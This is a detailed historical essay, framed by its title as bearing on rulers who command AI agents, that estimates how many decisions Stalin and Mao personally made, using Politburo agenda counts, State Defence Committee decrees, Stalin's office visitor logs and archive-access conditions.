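# How Much Stalin and Mao Decided Themselves, and What That Implies for a Ruler Commanding AI

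## What a ruler's decision load is, and which records measure it

Joseph Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the end of the 1920s until his death in 1953. Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party from the 1940s until his death in 1976, and the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949. Each could overrule any official on any subject, but he could read only a small part of what officials wrote, so other people decided most matters whether or not he wished it. Historians can now estimate how small that part was, because Russia opened many Soviet papers after 1991 and the Chinese party has published some of Mao's.

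A ruler's decision load is the number of matters that reach him for decision in a given time, and the attention they demand. Estimates of Stalin's and Mao's loads are part of Soviet and Chinese history, but they also bear on a newer claim that a ruler served by AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) would escape the limits that officials placed on Stalin and Mao.

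### The bodies through which they ruled

In the Soviet Union the Communist Party stood above the state, and a small committee, the Politburo, led the party. The party's Central Committee formally elected the Politburo, but in practice the sitting leaders chose their new colleagues. *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship* (Rees, 2004) lists ten full members and three candidate members for February 1932. Almost all had another large job, such as running heavy industry, the railways, the army or the party in Ukraine.

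The party Secretariat and its sister body, the Orgburo, prepared the Politburo's business, sent out its decisions and managed appointments. Stalin headed the Secretariat as General Secretary from 1922, but from 1929 he left its meetings almost entirely to deputies, first Vyacheslav Molotov and then Lazar Kaganovich. The government was Sovnarkom, the Council of People's Commissars, which became the Council of Ministers in 1946. It dealt mainly with the economy, while the commissariats (ministries) for foreign affairs, defence and the police answered directly to the Politburo. Molotov chaired Sovnarkom from December 1930, and Stalin took over in 1941. Stalin also chaired the wartime State Defence Committee (GKO), which held the highest authority from June 1941 to September 1945.

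China's Communists borrowed much of this design. They too had a Politburo, and from 1956 a smaller Standing Committee inside it. The Central Committee's offices carried papers to and from the leaders and ran the party's daily business. The State Planning Commission, founded in 1952, set economic targets on the Soviet model. Mao chaired the party and left the State Council, which was the government from 1954, to Zhou Enlai.

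The name at the head of a decree does not reliably show who made the decision. Rees explains in *Leaders and Their Institutions* that a Soviet Politburo decision could go out as a Central Committee resolution, a joint decree of party and government, or an order of a single commissariat.

### Four quantities

How much Stalin decided depends on what one counts. Recorded decisions are those entered in an official register in the name of the ruler or his committee, whether or not he looked at them. Matters put before him are those that someone gave him in writing or raised in his presence. Matters he changed are those where he caused the outcome to differ from the proposal. Matters he started are those nobody had proposed before he spoke or wrote about them.

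An invented case shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that in August 1934 the commissariat for timber wants forty lorries for a logging trust near Archangel. Its staff write the request as a draft decree, since the Politburo considered no question without a draft attached. The Secretariat circulates the draft, and officials poll the members then in Moscow one by one (*oprosom*) instead of holding a meeting. The members agree, and a clerk registers the result as a Politburo decision. Stalin, the Politburo's leading member, is on holiday by the Black Sea and never hears of the request. The decree raises the count of recorded decisions by one, but doesn't change the counts of matters put before him, matters he changed or matters he started.

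The decree would have entered the other counts if events had gone slightly differently. If Kaganovich had telegraphed the draft and Stalin had wired back his agreement, it would also have counted as a matter put before him. If Stalin had cut the forty lorries to twenty-five, it would have counted as a decision he changed. It would have counted as one he started only if he had asked, unprompted, why the trust had no transport.

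A personal decision is a matter that the ruler himself read or heard and then settled, changed or started. This includes a draft he read and approved unchanged, but not one that passed while he was busy elsewhere. A ruler may have made more or fewer personal decisions than the records show. The Politburo's register grew by some two to three thousand entries in a typical year, far more than anyone could have considered carefully. But Stalin also settled matters by telephone, and sometimes a hint from him had the effect of an order. At the 1934 party congress he mildly criticised three commissars, which no clerk could have recorded as a decision, and Rees writes that other delegates responded with a storm of denunciations.

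### The attention budget

The limit on personal decisions is arithmetical. Let *N* be the number of matters that arise in a year, *r* the share of them that subordinates refer to the ruler, *m* the average number of minutes he spends on each, and *T* the minutes he can work. Then

*N* × *r* × *m* ≤ *T*

Suppose a ruler works 3,000 hours a year, or 180,000 minutes, in a state where 60,000 matters a year need a decision from somebody fairly senior. If subordinates refer one in ten to him, he has thirty minutes for each of 6,000 matters. If they grow nervous and refer one in five, he has fifteen minutes for each. These figures are invented, and they overstate his time per matter, because the same 180,000 minutes must also cover his own initiatives, speeches, ceremonies and illnesses. His time is also spread unevenly. A war or a famine can take up weeks, leaving only seconds for smaller matters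 such as lorries.

When the matters referred to a ruler would take more time than he has, he can have fewer referred to him, spend less time on each, or let some wait.

Referral means passing a matter up to a superior who could have left it to the subordinate, and rulers try to limit it. In April 1931, at Stalin's proposal, the Politburo told the Secretariat and Molotov to settle current requests from the provinces themselves and send up only the especially important ones. The drawback is that people with their own aims then make the decisions. The ruler also doesn't fully control how much is referred, because subordinates choose what to send up. The economist Paul Gregory uses the phrase "dictator's curse" for a situation in which a ruler's power to decide everything gives subordinates reason to decide as little as possible.

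A ruler who spends less time on each matter still formally makes the decision but has less control over its content. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, their survey of research in the Soviet archives, mention a Politburo meeting of 5 March 1932 with 69 people present and 171 points on the agenda. Even an eight-hour meeting would have allowed less than three minutes a point. Stephen Wheatcroft, in a chapter of Rees's volume, concludes that such meetings mostly processed documents. Members accepted a draft, rejected it, postponed it or sent it to a commission for rewriting, and whoever did the writing determined the substance.

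Letting matters wait is tempting because it takes none of the ruler's time. If the ruler in the example insisted on forty minutes for each of his 6,000 matters, he would settle 4,500 and carry 1,500 into the next year, when the same thing would happen again. The officials concerned would either act without permission or do nothing. Rees finds something like this after 1932, when formal Politburo sessions became rare and each got through only a small part of its agenda. Much of the rest was handled by polling members or by small commissions, so the backlog at formal sessions overstates how much went undecided.

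The formula still applies when a ruler has a larger private office. An assistant who sorts the papers decides which ones the ruler will not see, which is another way of referring less to the ruler. Molotov and Kaganovich did this sorting for Stalin on a large scale.

### Why subordinates distort

The arithmetic so far applies to a ruler who receives true information and whose orders are carried out. Distortion occurs when subordinates, for their own reasons, change what he is told or how they carry out his orders. It requires a subordinate whose aims differ from the ruler's and who knows something the ruler cannot easily check.

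Gregory and Harrison point out that a superior gives an order because the subordinate would otherwise do something else. A Soviet industrial minister, for example, answered for results, so he wanted plentiful supplies and targets he could meet. He also knew far better than Moscow's planners what his factories could make. So ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the Soviet planning commission, while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises.

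These wants depended more on an official's post than on who held it. Sergo Ordzhonikidze hunted "disloyal" managers when he ran the party's control commission, but ardently defended them once he was minister of heavy industry. Kaganovich spoke for the general interest as overseer of transport, but began demanding more rails and investment as soon as he took over the railways. Both were among Stalin's closest associates, which suggests that choosing loyal people would not have solved the problem.

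Checkers can help a ruler get accurate reports. Gregory and Harrison argue that Stalin kept Gosplan small and free of responsibility for production so that somebody near him had no reason to lie about it. But the ruler has to read the checkers' reports too, which takes time from his other work. Checkers can also be biased, and in Rees's account the control agencies often pushed policy towards exaggeration. Some disobedience served the ruler's own ends, because orders from the centre contained so many planning mistakes that factories could often fulfil them only through unauthorised barter.

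### What the records can measure

Soviet officials kept unusually extensive written records. After 1991, historians gained access to the main party and state archives, including GARF for government records, RGAE for economic records and RGASPI for party records from the Stalin era. Two important collections, the Presidential Archive and the security service's archive, stayed largely closed.

The Politburo's minutes record the agenda, those present and the decision, often with its text. They omit debate and votes, and they are least detailed on foreign affairs, defence and internal security, which went into secret "special files". Most of the preparatory papers, which would show who drafted and who altered a decision, were in the Presidential Archive, which was closed to researchers when Rees published in 2004. The files of the Central Committee's departments, where some proposals began, did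 not survive 1941. Historians can therefore count recorded decisions with some confidence, but they have only partial evidence of how many matters were changed.

How much went unwritten is less clear. Gregory and Harrison are struck by how fully the exercise of Soviet power was recorded on paper, and see no sign that Stalin gave hard decisions orally to avoid being formally associated with them. Rees stresses the private conversations and telephone calls that left no trace. Both can be right, because a decision that began in a conversation usually ended in a document, but the document may not show whose idea it was. The matters Stalin started are therefore the hardest to count. Rees adds that, for 1930 to 1936, historians know more about how the government worked when Stalin was on holiday than when he was in Moscow, because distance forced him to write. The best evidence on what he changed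 therefore comes from months that were not typical.

In China, the party's Central Archives are closed to independent researchers, who rely instead on official selections of Mao's manuscripts, day-by-day chronicles of his life compiled by party historians, and the memoirs of colleagues and staff. These sources contain many written instructions (*pishi*), the comments that a Chinese leader writes on a document and that officials treat as orders. If the editors print two hundred comments from one year, Mao wrote at least two hundred, but outside researchers can't tell how many papers he passed without comment or never received. The editors also had reasons to leave things out, so the absence of a warning from a printed volume is weak evidence that Mao never saw it.

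| What is counted | Soviet evidence | Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | Politburo agendas and minutes, nearly complete | No open register |
| Matters put before the ruler | Letters and telegrams, mainly from holidays; the list of office visitors gives names and times but no subjects | Reports that he answered or circulated, where editors chose to print them |
| Matters he changed | Corrections on drafts, many still closed | Written instructions, a selection of unknown size |
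| Matters he started | Letters and notes; talk mostly lost | Telegrams and notes, from the same selection |

Comparisons between Stalin and Mao have to account for a difference in the records. The total amount of Politburo business is known, so historians can estimate what share of it Stalin handled. No such total is known for Mao, but historians can use his printed comments to study closely how he dealt with the papers he answered.

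### Access now

Russian archives have become harder to use. Catriona Kelly, a historian of Russian culture, says in Times Higher Education's *Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study Russia from afar* that access kept improving after 2000, while another scholar quoted there says it began to narrow in 2014. In 2016 the historian Igor Kurlyandskii complained in Meduza's *Stalin's orders, the Politburo's decisions, and the Social Revolutionaries* that part of the Central Committee and Stalin holdings at RGASPI was closed. The federal archive agency came under the president's administration that year. Bryson (2025), in *Russian History without Russia*, knows of no law that bars foreigners from the reading rooms, but describes visa refusals, a new requirement for advance permission and the reclassification of files. Bryson says these make access largely theoretical for British, American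 and EU scholars.

Russian citizens have better access, but it is uneven. SRAS, a firm that sells research services in these archives, reports in *Russian Archive Diaries* (2026) that GARF was working as usual in January 2026, while RGASPI had closed the personal files of prominent Communists and classified many other papers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the dark* (2025) reports that the archive agency now restricts the case files of Stalin's victims to their relatives, although Russian law opens such files after 75 years.

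The damage to the study of Stalin's decision load is limited so far. The Politburo's agendas for 1919 to 1952, the list of visitors to his office and his correspondence with Kaganovich are all in print, and the Hoover Institution in California holds large microfilm collections, so scholars can still check the main counts. Progress on the drafts, which would show what he altered, depends on access to the archives in Moscow.

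China opened its archives less widely and has largely closed them again. In the 2000s the Foreign Ministry and many provincial archives let researchers see files from the 1950s and 1960s, but from about 2012 they withdrew a large part of them. The archives law in force since 2021 shortened the normal closed period from thirty years to twenty-five, but it lets archives keep sensitive material closed for longer. The central party papers from Mao's time remain closed to researchers.

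## Decision counts: the Soviet Politburo's registers, 1919–1952

The Politburo's agendas for 1919 to 1952 list about 74,000 items, or about 2,200 a year. Historians treat the agendas as a register of recorded decisions. This is the most complete count that survives from Stalin's rule, but it covers all business done in the Politburo's name and doesn't show how much of it any one member did.

An item began when a commissariat, a regional party committee or a senior politician sent the Secretariat a question with a draft resolution. The Secretariat either put the question on the agenda of the next session or circulated it to members. Once they had agreed, a clerk entered the decision as a point in the minutes (called "protocols" in Russian). Stalin signed the protocols, and after 1930 Kaganovich signed them when Stalin was away. The Secretariat then sent extracts by special courier to the officials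 who had to act on them, and lists of the decisions to all members of the Central Committee, and all recipients had to return the papers.

Clerks also included in each protocol the decisions members had made since the previous protocol, so there could be a protocol without a meeting. In 1951 the Politburo held no formal session, but its six protocols covered more than 3,000 items.

Each item records one decision, however large or small. In *The Dictator's Orders*, Gregory finds decisions about which factory would get three cars and who could travel abroad alongside approvals of national economic plans. A single problem could also produce dozens of entries. At the start of 1933, during the famine, the Politburo insisted that it would issue no more grain to the countryside, but between 7 February and 20 July it approved 35 issues of food grain and 13 of seed, according to R. W. Davies, Melanie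 Ilič and Oleg Khlevniuk in the volume edited by Rees.

Rees and Wheatcroft each counted the items, working largely from the same published catalogue of agendas.

| Year | Items, Rees's count | Items, Wheatcroft's count | Share approved at formal sessions (Rees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 1,697 | 1,525 | 88% |
| 1930 | 2,891 | 2,866 | 38% |
| 1934 | 3,890 | 3,945 | 7% |
| 1937 | 3,573 | 3,425 | 0.6% |
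| 1944 | 903 | 908 | no sessions |
| 1951 | 3,265 | 3,214 | no sessions |

The two totals differ slightly in most years, but by about a fifth in 1926. Both more than double between 1923 and 1934, fall steeply during the war and rise again from 1949. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*, gives a similar average of about 3,000 items a year for that decade.

### From meetings to polling

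In 1923 the Politburo met in formal session 80 times and approved 88 per cent of its decisions there. Approval at a session did not always mean that the members had decided the matter together. Leon Trotsky, then a member, complained that others settled the key questions beforehand without him. Boris Bazhanov, who worked as Stalin's secretary, recalled that in 1924 and 1925 Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev went through the main points in Stalin's office before each meeting.

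From August 1928 the Politburo also held closed working sessions, so until 1932 the leaders met much more often than the number of formal sessions suggests. By 1930 it usually held formal sessions on the 5th, 15th and 25th of the month and working sessions on the 10th, 20th and 30th. On average 17 people attended the working sessions of 1931, and Stalin always came when he was in Moscow. These sessions typically issued about twenty decisions in a day and once as many as 47. Rees counts 75 formal sessions in 1927 and 37 in 1931, but the 1931 total is 73 with the working sessions included.

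The formal sessions had meanwhile become very large. Average attendance rose from nine in 1922 to 67 in 1932, and only seven of those 67 were full members of the Politburo. The rest were mostly members of the Central Committee and the party's control commission. The session of 5 March 1932 mentioned by Gregory and Harrison, with its 69 people and 171 points, therefore had normal attendance but an unusually long agenda. Rees's figures imply between 31 and 48 approved items a session that year, depending on whether the working sessions are included. Besides processing drafts, the formal sessions let the leaders explain and defend policy to a wider circle of senior officials, who lost this chance to hear from them when the sessions dwindled.

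In 1933 working sessions stopped, formal sessions fell to 24, and polling (*oprosom*) took over almost everything else. Members approved 208 items by poll in 1923, 2,137 in 1932 and 3,498 in 1934, and by 1936 polling accounted for 97 per cent of the total. In principle a member could object to a polled draft and have the Politburo discuss it. Rees does not know whether members ever used this right, and he calls the practice "pseudo-consultation". Most members were running a commissariat or a region and had little time to study three thousand drafts a year or discuss them with one another.

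Small commissions handled much of the work on the polled items. Kaganovich, who managed the Politburo's business for Stalin, used them heavily and sat on many himself. Some commissions could act without returning to the Politburo for approval. Gregory cites one on gold reserves that Stalin authorized in 1934 to take any measure it thought necessary in the Politburo's name. The Politburo had then agreed in advance to decisions without knowing what they would be.

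On 14 April 1937, at Stalin's initiative, the Politburo set up two standing five-man commissions. One handled secret questions, including foreign policy, and consisted of Stalin, Molotov, Kaganovich, the defence commissar Kliment Voroshilov and the police chief Nikolai Ezhov. The other handled the economy and had Vlas Chubar and Anastas Mikoyan in place of Voroshilov and Ezhov. Siegelbaum notes that the first commission was supposed to prepare questions for the Politburo and settle them itself only "in case of especial urgency". In practice the two commissions replaced the full Politburo. Stalin justified the commissions in a note, saying that the other party secretaries were overloaded or often away while the number of secret questions kept growing. Rees doubts this explanation because the commissions included the same overloaded men.

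The two counts for 1937 differ far more on procedure than on the total. Rees lists 1,314 items as polled and 2,236 as "decisions of the Politburo", a label that does not necessarily mean anyone consulted the wider membership. Wheatcroft lists 3,186 as polled and 217 as decisions. Polling collapsed in the summer of 1937 by Rees's count and in 1939 by Wheatcroft's. Both show that it had ended by 1940, when the Politburo held two formal sessions. The Politburo held none from 1941 to 1944. In December 1945 it resolved, again at Stalin's proposal, to meet every Tuesday, but it met only six or seven times in 1946 and twice more before Stalin's last year.

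### Attempts to reduce the load

In the early 1930s the leadership tried to limit the number of items on each agenda, the time for presenting them, and the amount of routine business that reached the Politburo. The clearest attempt was the resolution of 30 April 1931, which assigned ordinary requests from the provinces to the Secretariat and Molotov.

The 1931 resolution did not bring the total down for long. The Politburo recorded 2,891 items in 1930 and 3,918 in 1931. The total fell to 3,737 in 1932 and 3,350 in 1933, then rose to 3,890 in 1934. It might have risen further without the resolution, but provincial requests were only one source of business. Commissars also kept appealing to the Politburo against rulings by Sovnarkom, the government, a habit Stalin complained about that September.

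According to Gregory and Harrison, referrals kept coming because officials at each level distrusted those below them, and those below knew that somebody above could revise whatever they decided. Passing even a trivial question upward was therefore safer than settling it. The dictator's curse thus left Stalin with many more decisions than he wished to make. A resolution telling officials to send up less did not protect an official who made a decision himself and got it wrong.

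The centre also had few people to do the work. In January 1930 the Central Committee's whole staff numbered 375, and Gregory finds that 226 of them worked in two departments, the secret department and the chancellery. Gosplan had about 900 employees, while each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000. Within the government's small planning staff, one person and a secretary handled all business concerning cars and aircraft. Gregory suggests that the leaders may have preferred a small staff because they trusted few specialists and feared that a large one would dilute their power. Because the centre had so few staff, most proposals came from the ministries that stood to gain from them.

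Sovnarkom was no better able to handle the excess work. It met 34 times in 1931, and its agenda filled with minor business, much of which it delegated to its own committees.

Gregory and Harrison report that the Soviet government issued almost 4,000 published decrees and more than 28,000 secret ones between 1930 and 1941, or roughly 2,700 a year in total. Only a handful of people knew of over 5,000 of the secret decrees. Wheatcroft's count of Politburo items comes to about 39,000 over the same twelve years. Adding the two totals would count some decisions twice, because many Politburo decisions were issued as government decrees.

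Changes in paperwork could also affect the totals. From 1930 Molotov and Stalin signed joint decrees of the government and the Central Committee, many of them important, but nobody submitted one to the Politburo for approval until June 1934. The Politburo received nine in the second half of 1934 and 124 in 1935. A historian looking only at the register might mistake these for new business.

### The State Defence Committee

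The leadership created the State Defence Committee (GKO) on 30 June 1941, eight days after the German invasion. Russia's Presidential Library, in *Unique materials entered the Collection "World War II in Archival Documents"* (2022), says that the committee's decrees and orders run from number 1 to number 9971. The committee lasted about 1,527 days, so it issued an average of about 6.5 a day. It was fastest at the start, issuing the first 500 in less than seven weeks, or more than ten a day. The next 500 took until December 1941.

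These decrees largely explain why the Politburo's register shrank. The GKO averaged almost 2,400 decrees a year, and the Politburo recorded about 1,100 items a year from 1942 to 1944. Together that is about 3,500 a year, close to the Politburo's total in the mid-1930s. The sum is rough, because historians have not yet worked out how wartime officials chose between a Politburo decision, a GKO decree and a government one. Even so, central business probably did not fall by the two-thirds that the Politburo's figures alone would imply.

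A single GKO number could also cover many decisions. The decree of 20 August 1945 that put Lavrenty Beria in charge of the uranium project has at least thirteen points. The GKO sent the full text to five men, and other officials received only the points that concerned them. Under one point, Beria was to organise the gathering of foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, with authority over every intelligence agency's work in that field. By signing the decree as chairman, Stalin therefore handed many later decisions to Beria.

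The surviving originals carry signatures and handwritten changes, so in principle someone could count how many decrees Stalin altered. The Presidential Library gives examples but no total. Stalin and Molotov both made many changes to the decree of 29 July 1941 that created a reserve army group under Georgy Zhukov and appointed a new chief of the General Staff. A decree of 16 October 1941, when German forces were nearing Moscow, is in Stalin's handwriting. Georgy Malenkov, another member of the committee, wrote the decree on the Mozhaisk defence line west of the capital. Officials' supporting notes for an August 1941 decree on gas masks for civilians were addressed to Molotov.

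These examples fit a division of labour in which Stalin kept military command and senior appointments while others handled supply. But small matters still reached him. In January 1942, for example, Mikoyan sent him notes with decrees on returning evacuated equipment to Moscow, one for a printing house and another for a machine-building plant.

Less than two weeks later, on 4 February, the committee divided the war economy among its members. Molotov took tanks, Beria took armaments, Malenkov took aircraft and Mikoyan took the army's supplies. In December 1942 the committee added an Operational Bureau, which supervised the defence industries, the railways and the main producers of fuel and metal from day to day. Molotov led the bureau until Beria replaced him in May 1944.

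Wartime commissariats also gave producers more freedom while keeping central control, as Khlevniuk (2020) describes in *Soviet Commissariats and the Decentralisation of Economic Management during the Great Patriotic War*. He treats that freedom as a way of correcting the contradictions of central planning. Many decisions that kept the war economy running would therefore never have needed a GKO decree. The committee's 6.5 decrees a day are a poor guide both to Stalin's own workload and to the number of decisions the war required.

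### How much of this was Stalin's own work

Stalin would have had time to skim every item in the Politburo's register or to study a fraction of them. At five minutes each, the 3,890 items of 1934 would have taken about 324 hours, or roughly a ninth of a 3,000-hour working year. At half an hour each, they would have taken almost two-thirds of the year, and he also had to deal with government decrees, foreign visitors and the police.

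Stalin's attendance gives a rough idea of how much business he was present for at meetings. He attended 66 of about 80 formal sessions in 1923 and 14 of 18 in 1934. If the items were spread evenly across sessions, he was in the room for about 72 per cent of the Politburo's decisions in 1923 and about 6 per cent in 1934, though his power was far greater in 1934. The remaining items reached him, if at all, as drafts to approve or in conversation, and the register does not show which drafts he read and which he approved without reading.

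The annual totals do not follow Stalin's working habits either. In 1942 he took no holiday and received visitors on 231 days, and the Politburo recorded 1,211 items. In 1951 he was on holiday for 154 days and received visitors in his Kremlin office on 47, yet the Politburo recorded more than 3,200 items. Rees interprets the increase after 1948 as an effort to restore the party's authority over the government. It probably does not mean that the ageing Stalin was working harder.

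Some items only confirmed what another body had already decided. In 1935 the Politburo approved about 300 Orgburo decisions and the 124 joint decrees. If each approval was recorded as one item, together they made up about 12 per cent of the year's total. Commissariats and commissions had drafted most of the rest.

The register, and so the count, also leaves out some of Stalin's personal decisions and some important initiatives that others took without him. In October 1934 the Politburo accepted Stalin's proposal to end bread rationing from the following January, one of the largest economic decisions of the decade, and kept it out of the minutes for secrecy. The Stakhanov movement, a campaign to make workers far exceed their output norms, began with a coal miner's record at the end of August 1935. Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk found no sign of it on the Politburo's agenda until a national conference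 in mid-November, and they attribute the start of the campaign largely to Ordzhonikidze, the commissar for heavy industry.

Thousands of decisions were still made in the Politburo's name when it was not meeting. *Stalin as Prime Minister* (Getty 2009) describes informal groups of top leaders, some of them not Politburo members, who met when they needed to and issued their decisions as Politburo resolutions. Getty calls these groups "kitchen cabinets" and compares the Politburo's decline with the way other governments work, where prime ministers also often settle business with a few colleagues before the full cabinet sees it.

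Sergei Syrtsov, who became a candidate member of the Politburo in 1929, complained that it was a fiction and that several members were regularly left out of its deliberations. After the war Stalin handled much of its business with a group of five, which grew to six, seven and then nine before shrinking to five again in 1949. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country, recalled that Stalin excluded some full members this way while including people who were not members. Kliment Voroshilov received no Politburo papers for years.

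A cabinet, a parliament or an electorate can remove a prime minister, but by 1932 there was no working procedure for removing Stalin. He also chose who came to the small meetings and what they discussed.

Gregory and Harrison instead describe Stalin as "continually immersed" in economic decisions and say he spent time on many minor matters. This need not contradict Getty, since Stalin could have been immersed in detail while working through a handful of colleagues. It is harder to establish how far his immersion extended.

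Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk find that Stalin's involvement was uneven. He arbitrated the big disputes over investment between the commissariats that wanted to spend and the planning and finance officials who wanted to restrain them. He specifically approved the concessions on grain during the famine, including the 48 issues of food grain and seed, and sometimes initiated them. But he largely left heavy industry to colleagues and paid little attention to many important matters on the Politburo's agenda. Much of what happened in farming never reached the agenda, because the agriculture commissariat, the collective farms and the peasants dealt with it. This seems the best reading of the evidence, because it explains why there are signs of Stalin's involvement in petty decisions but few in some important fields.

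Surviving drafts show how much work could lie behind a single entry. In 1951 Malenkov proposed that industrial output should grow by 80 per cent over the five-year plan. Stalin cut this to 70 per cent in the margin and raised the targets for grain, flax, sugar beet and sunflower seed. Gregory also describes a meeting on 25 December 1947 at which Stalin called the investment plan swollen and wanted it reduced from 60 billion roubles to 40 billion. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and Stalin finally signed a plan for 55 billion. Gregory calls this a Politburo meeting, but the only formal session Rees lists for 1947 was on 13 December, so it was presumably one of the informal gatherings.

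Stalin valued Voznesensky for telling him his objections openly, while the others settled their differences before they came to him. The others knew that "I can't know everything," Stalin said, "and they want to make me a rubber stamp." Voznesensky's colleagues later conspired against him, and the regime executed him for treason.

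## Hours: the record of visitors to Stalin's office

From the 1920s until Stalin's death, secretaries outside his Kremlin office kept lists of his visitors and, in time, noted the minute at which each person entered and left. Historians can use these lists to estimate how much time Stalin spent in meetings there and with whom. This partly fills a gap in the Politburo's papers, which do not show how many hours he spent on its business. The secretaries did not record what anyone discussed, so historians must look elsewhere for the decisions that came out of the meetings.

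### How the secretaries kept the lists

The earliest lists, from 1924 to 1926, covered everyone who asked for an appointment. An introduction to the published lists, translated as *Records of persons Visited Stalin (1924-1953)* (2022), describes a summary for December 1925 to May 1926 that names 355 people and why each had come. Of these, 167 did not get in. On 11 May 1926, eighteen people asked to see Stalin and he received one. Andrei Zhdanov, later a party secretary and one of Stalin's closest colleagues, was among those turned away.

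The secretaries later listed only the people who entered, so only the early lists give some idea of the demand for Stalin's time. They added the time of entry from September 1927 and the time of departure from October 1929, so the later lists show how much time he gave his visitors.

The times are precise. On 5 July 1939 Zhdanov was in the office from 20:45 to 20:47, and on 19 December that year Voroshilov spent eight and a quarter hours there. Visitors' recollections are much less reliable. Vyacheslav Malyshev, a long-serving industrial commissar, recorded a fifteen-minute visit in his diary as "about an hour" and a 70-minute visit as about three hours.

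The record also contains mistakes and oddities. On 15 July 1935 the last named visitor left at 18:20, but a note at the foot of the list gives 20:00 as the time the last people left. During Stalin's holiday in 1933 his colleagues met in his office 21 times without him, usually with Kaganovich at the head of the list. Interpreters, photographers and stenographers count as visitors too. On 31 March 1937 Stalin spent almost ten hours with a stenographer, presumably to work on a text rather than to decide anything.

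The journal *Istoricheskii arkhiv* published the lists between 1994 and 1998, and Wheatcroft's project at the University of Melbourne turned them into a database. In his chapter in the Rees volume, *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, Wheatcroft (2004) counts about 2,800 visitors, 30,000 entries and 10,800 hours of meetings between 1930 and 1953. The average visitor came about ten times, but Molotov came 2,927 times and was present for 8,169 hours, or about 77 per cent of the total. Malenkov was second with 33 per cent.

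### Office hours by year

| Year | Days on holiday | Days with visitors | Office hours | Hours per day with visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 66 | 167 | 407 | 2.4 |
| 1934 | 94 | 140 | 501 | 3.6 |
| 1937 | 0 | 241 | 828 | 3.4 |
| 1939 | 0 | 250 | 931 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 0 | 231 | 1,009 | 4.4 |
| 1947 | 104 | 136 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 1951 | 154 | 47 | 94 | 2.0 |
| 1952 | 101 | 37 | 73 | 2.0 |

The first three columns of figures come from Wheatcroft, and the last is hours divided by days. If Stalin worked 3,000 hours a year, as assumed earlier for a ruler, office meetings would have taken a third of his time in 1942, a sixth in 1934 and about 3 per cent in 1951.

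Stalin took no long summer holiday from 1937 to 1944, which partly explains the high totals for those years. He did not make up for long holidays by seeing more people on his return. In 1939 he received visitors on 69 per cent of his working days, but in 1950, when he was away for 143 days, he did so on only 28 per cent of the remaining days.

By the late 1930s the meetings usually began in the evening and often ran until three, four or five in the morning, so commissars and Politburo members had to keep the same hours. Charles de Gaulle asked Stalin in December 1944 why he worked so hard, and Stalin blamed "a bad Russian habit" and the scale of the work.

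### A conflicting figure for 1934

Gregory and Harrison report that Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, more than three times Wheatcroft's total of 501 hours. But Stalin received visitors on only 140 days that year, so 1,700 hours would have meant about twelve hours of meetings on each of those days. Formal Politburo sessions don't explain the difference, because he attended only 14 in 1934, which would have added just 112 hours even at eight hours each.

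The larger figure probably counts each colleague's time separately, so that an hour Stalin spent with four colleagues counts as four hours. For every year, Wheatcroft lists the eight politicians who spent longest in the office and the share of Stalin's meeting time that each attended. In 1934 the shares run from 68 per cent for Molotov and 67 per cent for Kaganovich down to 16 per cent for Mikhail Kalinin, the formal head of state. They add up to 344 per cent because several of the men were usually in the room together, and 344 per cent of 501 hours is about 1,720 hours.

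Gregory and Harrison took their figure from Khlevniuk's 1996 book on the Politburo. Wheatcroft notes that an appendix to that book gives the number and duration of visits between 1931 and 1939. Adding up the durations of separate visits would give the visitors' combined time rather than Stalin's own. The figure may have been calculated this way, but that is an inference from the arithmetic. It assumes that the sum covered only the leading politicians, since including every other visitor would have produced a higher total.

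The 501-hour figure fits the number of days on which Stalin received anyone, so it is the better estimate of his own time in the office. Gregory and Harrison used the 1,700-hour figure to show how heavily the dictator's curse weighed on him. At 501 hours, meetings in the office took up far less of his year than they supposed. The correction does not reduce the separate burden of paperwork that officials sent him.

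### Minutes for each decision

If Stalin had spent all his office time in 1934 on Politburo business, divided equally among the 3,945 items Wheatcroft counted, each item would have had 7.6 minutes. In 1951 each would have had less than two minutes. The figure for 1942 is 50 minutes, mainly because the GKO had taken over much of the Politburo's work. Including the GKO's decrees, which averaged about 2,400 a year, lowers this to about 17 minutes.

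These averages illustrate the scale of the problem and do not measure the attention any one decision received. Stalin also used the office to see ambassadors, foreign writers, aircraft designers and police chiefs about matters that might never reach the Politburo's agenda. A single conversation could settle the policy on dozens of similar requests, and a dispute over the investment plan could take an evening. He could also approve a draft at his desk or at home without seeing anyone.

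Between 1934 and 1951 Stalin's office hours fell by 81 per cent, while the number of Politburo items fell by only 19 per cent. Officials could evidently keep producing recorded decisions at almost the old rate while Stalin spent far less time meeting people in his office.

That does not by itself prove that his colleagues made the decisions without him. To give each item in 1951 the 7.6 minutes available in 1934, Stalin would have needed about 314 more hours of reading or telephone calls. He could have fitted this in by working roughly an hour and a half more on each of the 211 days when he was not on holiday. What historians have learned about how his deputies ran the government after the war is stronger evidence that many decisions passed without his attention.

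### Who got the time

The time people spent in Stalin's office changed with the jobs they held. From January to November 1930, Molotov attended only 4 of the 88 meetings there. In December he became head of Sovnarkom, the government, and attended 11 of 15. He was then by far the most regular visitor until the late 1940s, except in 1942, when Malenkov narrowly overtook him.

The police chief Ezhov had access to Stalin for a much shorter period. In 1937, as mass arrests spread through the party and the country, he spent 544 hours with Stalin, although he was only a candidate member of the Politburo. In the whole of 1936, Stalin had spent 343 hours with all his visitors combined. Stalin cancelled his summer holiday in 1937 and more than doubled his hours in the office, so the time he gave to the terror did not all come from other business.

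Wheatcroft also calculates what share of the participation in these meetings belonged to particular groups, in figures that he calls preliminary.

| Year | Military | Government | State security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 7.5% | 32.9% | 8.1% |
| 1938 | 10.9% | 43.2% | 14.4% |
| 1939 | 22.7% | 46.2% | 7.8% |
| 1943 | 35.3% | 27.2% | 10.7% |
| 1944 | 40.8% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| 1947 | 5.9% | 44.5% | 12.3% |
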